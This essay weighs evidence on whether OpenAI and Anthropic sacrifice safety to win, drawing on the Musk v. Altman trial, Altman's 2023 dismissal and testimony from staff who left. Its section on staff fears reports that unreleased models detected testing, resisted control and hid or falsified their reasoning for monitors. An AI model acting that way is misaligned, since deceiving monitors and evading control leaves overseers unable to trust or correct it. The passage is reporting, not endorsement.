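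A gap between private and public words isn't always a sign of greed. In a January 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, because publishing everything might help an unscrupulous group build something unsafe. In the meantime, he thought sharing was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". So the founders were using the principle of openness to attract staff while expecting to abandon it later, at least partly for the sake of safety.

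### How the case stands

A nine-person advisory jury unanimously decided on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that jurors had to stop there under the verdict form's instructions, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes Musk as saying that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk has a competing company, but his complaint could be sound even if his motive was selfish.

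Musk said he would appeal, but by August he had not filed a notice. To appeal before the rest of the case ended, he needed a separate final judgment, which the judge had not entered. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully restrict competition were still open, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. She had doubts about the competition claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. That slightly supports the developers' account of the pressure on them, though a company can face fierce competition and also enjoy it.

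### Why the board dismissed Altman

Most of what OpenAI's directors have said about dismissing Altman in November 2023 concerns his honesty. His return within days is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI puts speed ahead of safety than it would be if they had dismissed him for going too fast. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the Musk v. Altman trial for The Verge, report that former director Helen Toner described a "pattern of behavior" and said no single act had led to the dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Mira Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A law firm that OpenAI hired to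 review the dismissal concluded in 2024 that concerns about safety or the pace of development hadn't caused it.

But the directors said they hadn't been told about some safety matters. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags. Microsoft had tested the model on users there before a joint safety board approved it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told directors the safety board had approved three features of GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

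OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to put safety ahead of the business, but directors can't delay a release they don't know about. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors had little confidence they were well enough informed to make decisions, according to Courthouse News. Altman may have withheld information from them so that OpenAI could move faster. But TechCrunch also reports complaints that he avoided conflict, and a chief executive who tells everyone what they want to hear would leave his directors just as badly informed.

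More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. We therefore can't tell from the signatures alone which employees supported Altman or wanted to move faster.

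### Staff who left OpenAI

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saw firsthand that his safety team was struggling to get computing power. His remark about "shiny products" was an inference about why, and a reasonable one, because he dealt with the people who refused his requests. But he couldn't see whether they wanted products for their own sake or feared that OpenAI would fall behind without them. He gave up a senior job by leaving, though he joined Anthropic within weeks.

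Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left that spring. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still a costly signal because he expected to lose the shares.

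He had seen some things himself, including the test of GPT-4 in India, which he described to The New York Times. He also told the newspaper that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, which is a judgement about the whole company. His willingness to lose shares is strong evidence that he believed this, but he could still have misjudged the company.

Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The concession was useful to OpenAI in a case brought by xAI's founder, but it doesn't excuse the company.

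### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a post, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

The whistleblower left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If he had waited until November, he would have owned part of Anthropic when it went public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI too, so it is hard to see how he could have profited from his warning.

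He didn't report any wrongdoing, so the headline is misleading when it calls him a whistleblower. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His fear was about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He had observed models that detected when someone was testing them. He also said that executives who chose their words carefully in public told colleagues in private that they were afraid.

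Coxon gave the two companies different motives. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which carries his post in Croatian, he thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He didn't accuse either company of simply loving to win. But he told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at work about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff feel more pressure than their rivals put on them.

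Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc concludes that the people involved are trapped rather than hypocritical, because they all think the risk is real and none of them thinks they can stop alone. The exchange is good evidence that they believe this, but it doesn't show that they are right. Anthropic later delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals.

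### Staff who fear their own models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

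Those are observations about the models from people who were in a position to make them. The sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, but that is a prediction. Several employees felt that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, which fits the belief explanation at least as well as it fits a preference for winning.

The companies hadn't released the models, so on this point they were doing what the worried staff wanted. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers loses sales, but it can use the model to build the next one faster, so a company bent on winning might do the same. How a developer uses the model internally is therefore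 better evidence of its motives than whether it sells it.

Mills's report has limits that were hard to avoid. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that she doesn't name the employees. Some sources may not have worked at any of the companies, and two dozen people are a small part of the companies' combined staff. Outsiders can't tell whether "many employees" means a tenth of the researchers or most of them.

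### Who leaves, who stays and who talks

People who resign in protest are usually more worried or more disillusioned than their colleagues, while those who stay have shares that could lose value if they alarm the public. Contracts and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also keep them quiet. The best testimony therefore goes against the interests or sympathies of the person giving it. One example is Hubinger's admission, ten weeks before his employer Anthropic went public, that the company has no plan. Another is Coxon's statement that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which weakened his own case.

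Staff also know less about motives than about events. *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a 2025 CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles, draws on more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom had worked at Meta, Google or OpenAI. They described shorter deadlines and a feeling that they had to keep up. Their accounts may not be independent support for the constraint explanation, because employees usually learn why a deadline exists from the managers who set it. If the managers blame competition, their staff will tend to repeat that to reporters.

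Employees' sincere concern about safety doesn't prove that their company shares it, either. A developer that cared only about winning would still want excellent researchers, and many of the best are worried about AI. It could hire them, let them speak frankly and overrule them on important decisions. Evidence about the company has to come from how it responded when staff asked it to give something up for safety.

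### Records that would say more

Much of that evidence presumably exists already, in documents that the companies haven't published.

| Record | What would suggest competition held the company back | What would suggest it preferred to win |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimates of what a delay would cost | Large losses to particular rivals | Small losses, but the company went ahead anyway |
| Board minutes on a release that testers doubted | Directors wanted to wait, but expected a rival to gain from it | Directors saw little danger from rivals and still refused to wait |
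| Refused requests for safety computing | The chips went to work needed to keep up | The chips went to work that could have waited |
| Instructions to lobbyists | The company sought the binding rules it asked for in public | The company worked against those rules in private |

The estimates would be the most useful, as long as somebody made them before the decision. Postponing pretraining was a modest sacrifice if Anthropic's staff calculated in October that it would set the company back two days, but a large one if they expected to lose two months, even if they turned out to be wrong. For OpenAI, the best source would be the papers its leaders saw before they released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts. Minutes from the two times its safety committee asked for a delay would show what worried the committee and how much the company expected to lose.

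Embedded evaluators could read these records without publishing them. Courts can also demand documents, and California's lawsuit may reveal more of OpenAI's. Representative Greg Casar said after Mills's report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. A hearing would help, but employees often don't see board papers, so Congress would learn more about motives if it also requested them.

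Whoever opens these records should ask for everything about a particular decision, so that neither the company nor its opponents can choose which pages are seen. Older documents will usually be more reliable than new ones. Brockman's journal became an exhibit in federal court, so executives who followed the trial now have good reason to write their diaries with a jury in mind.
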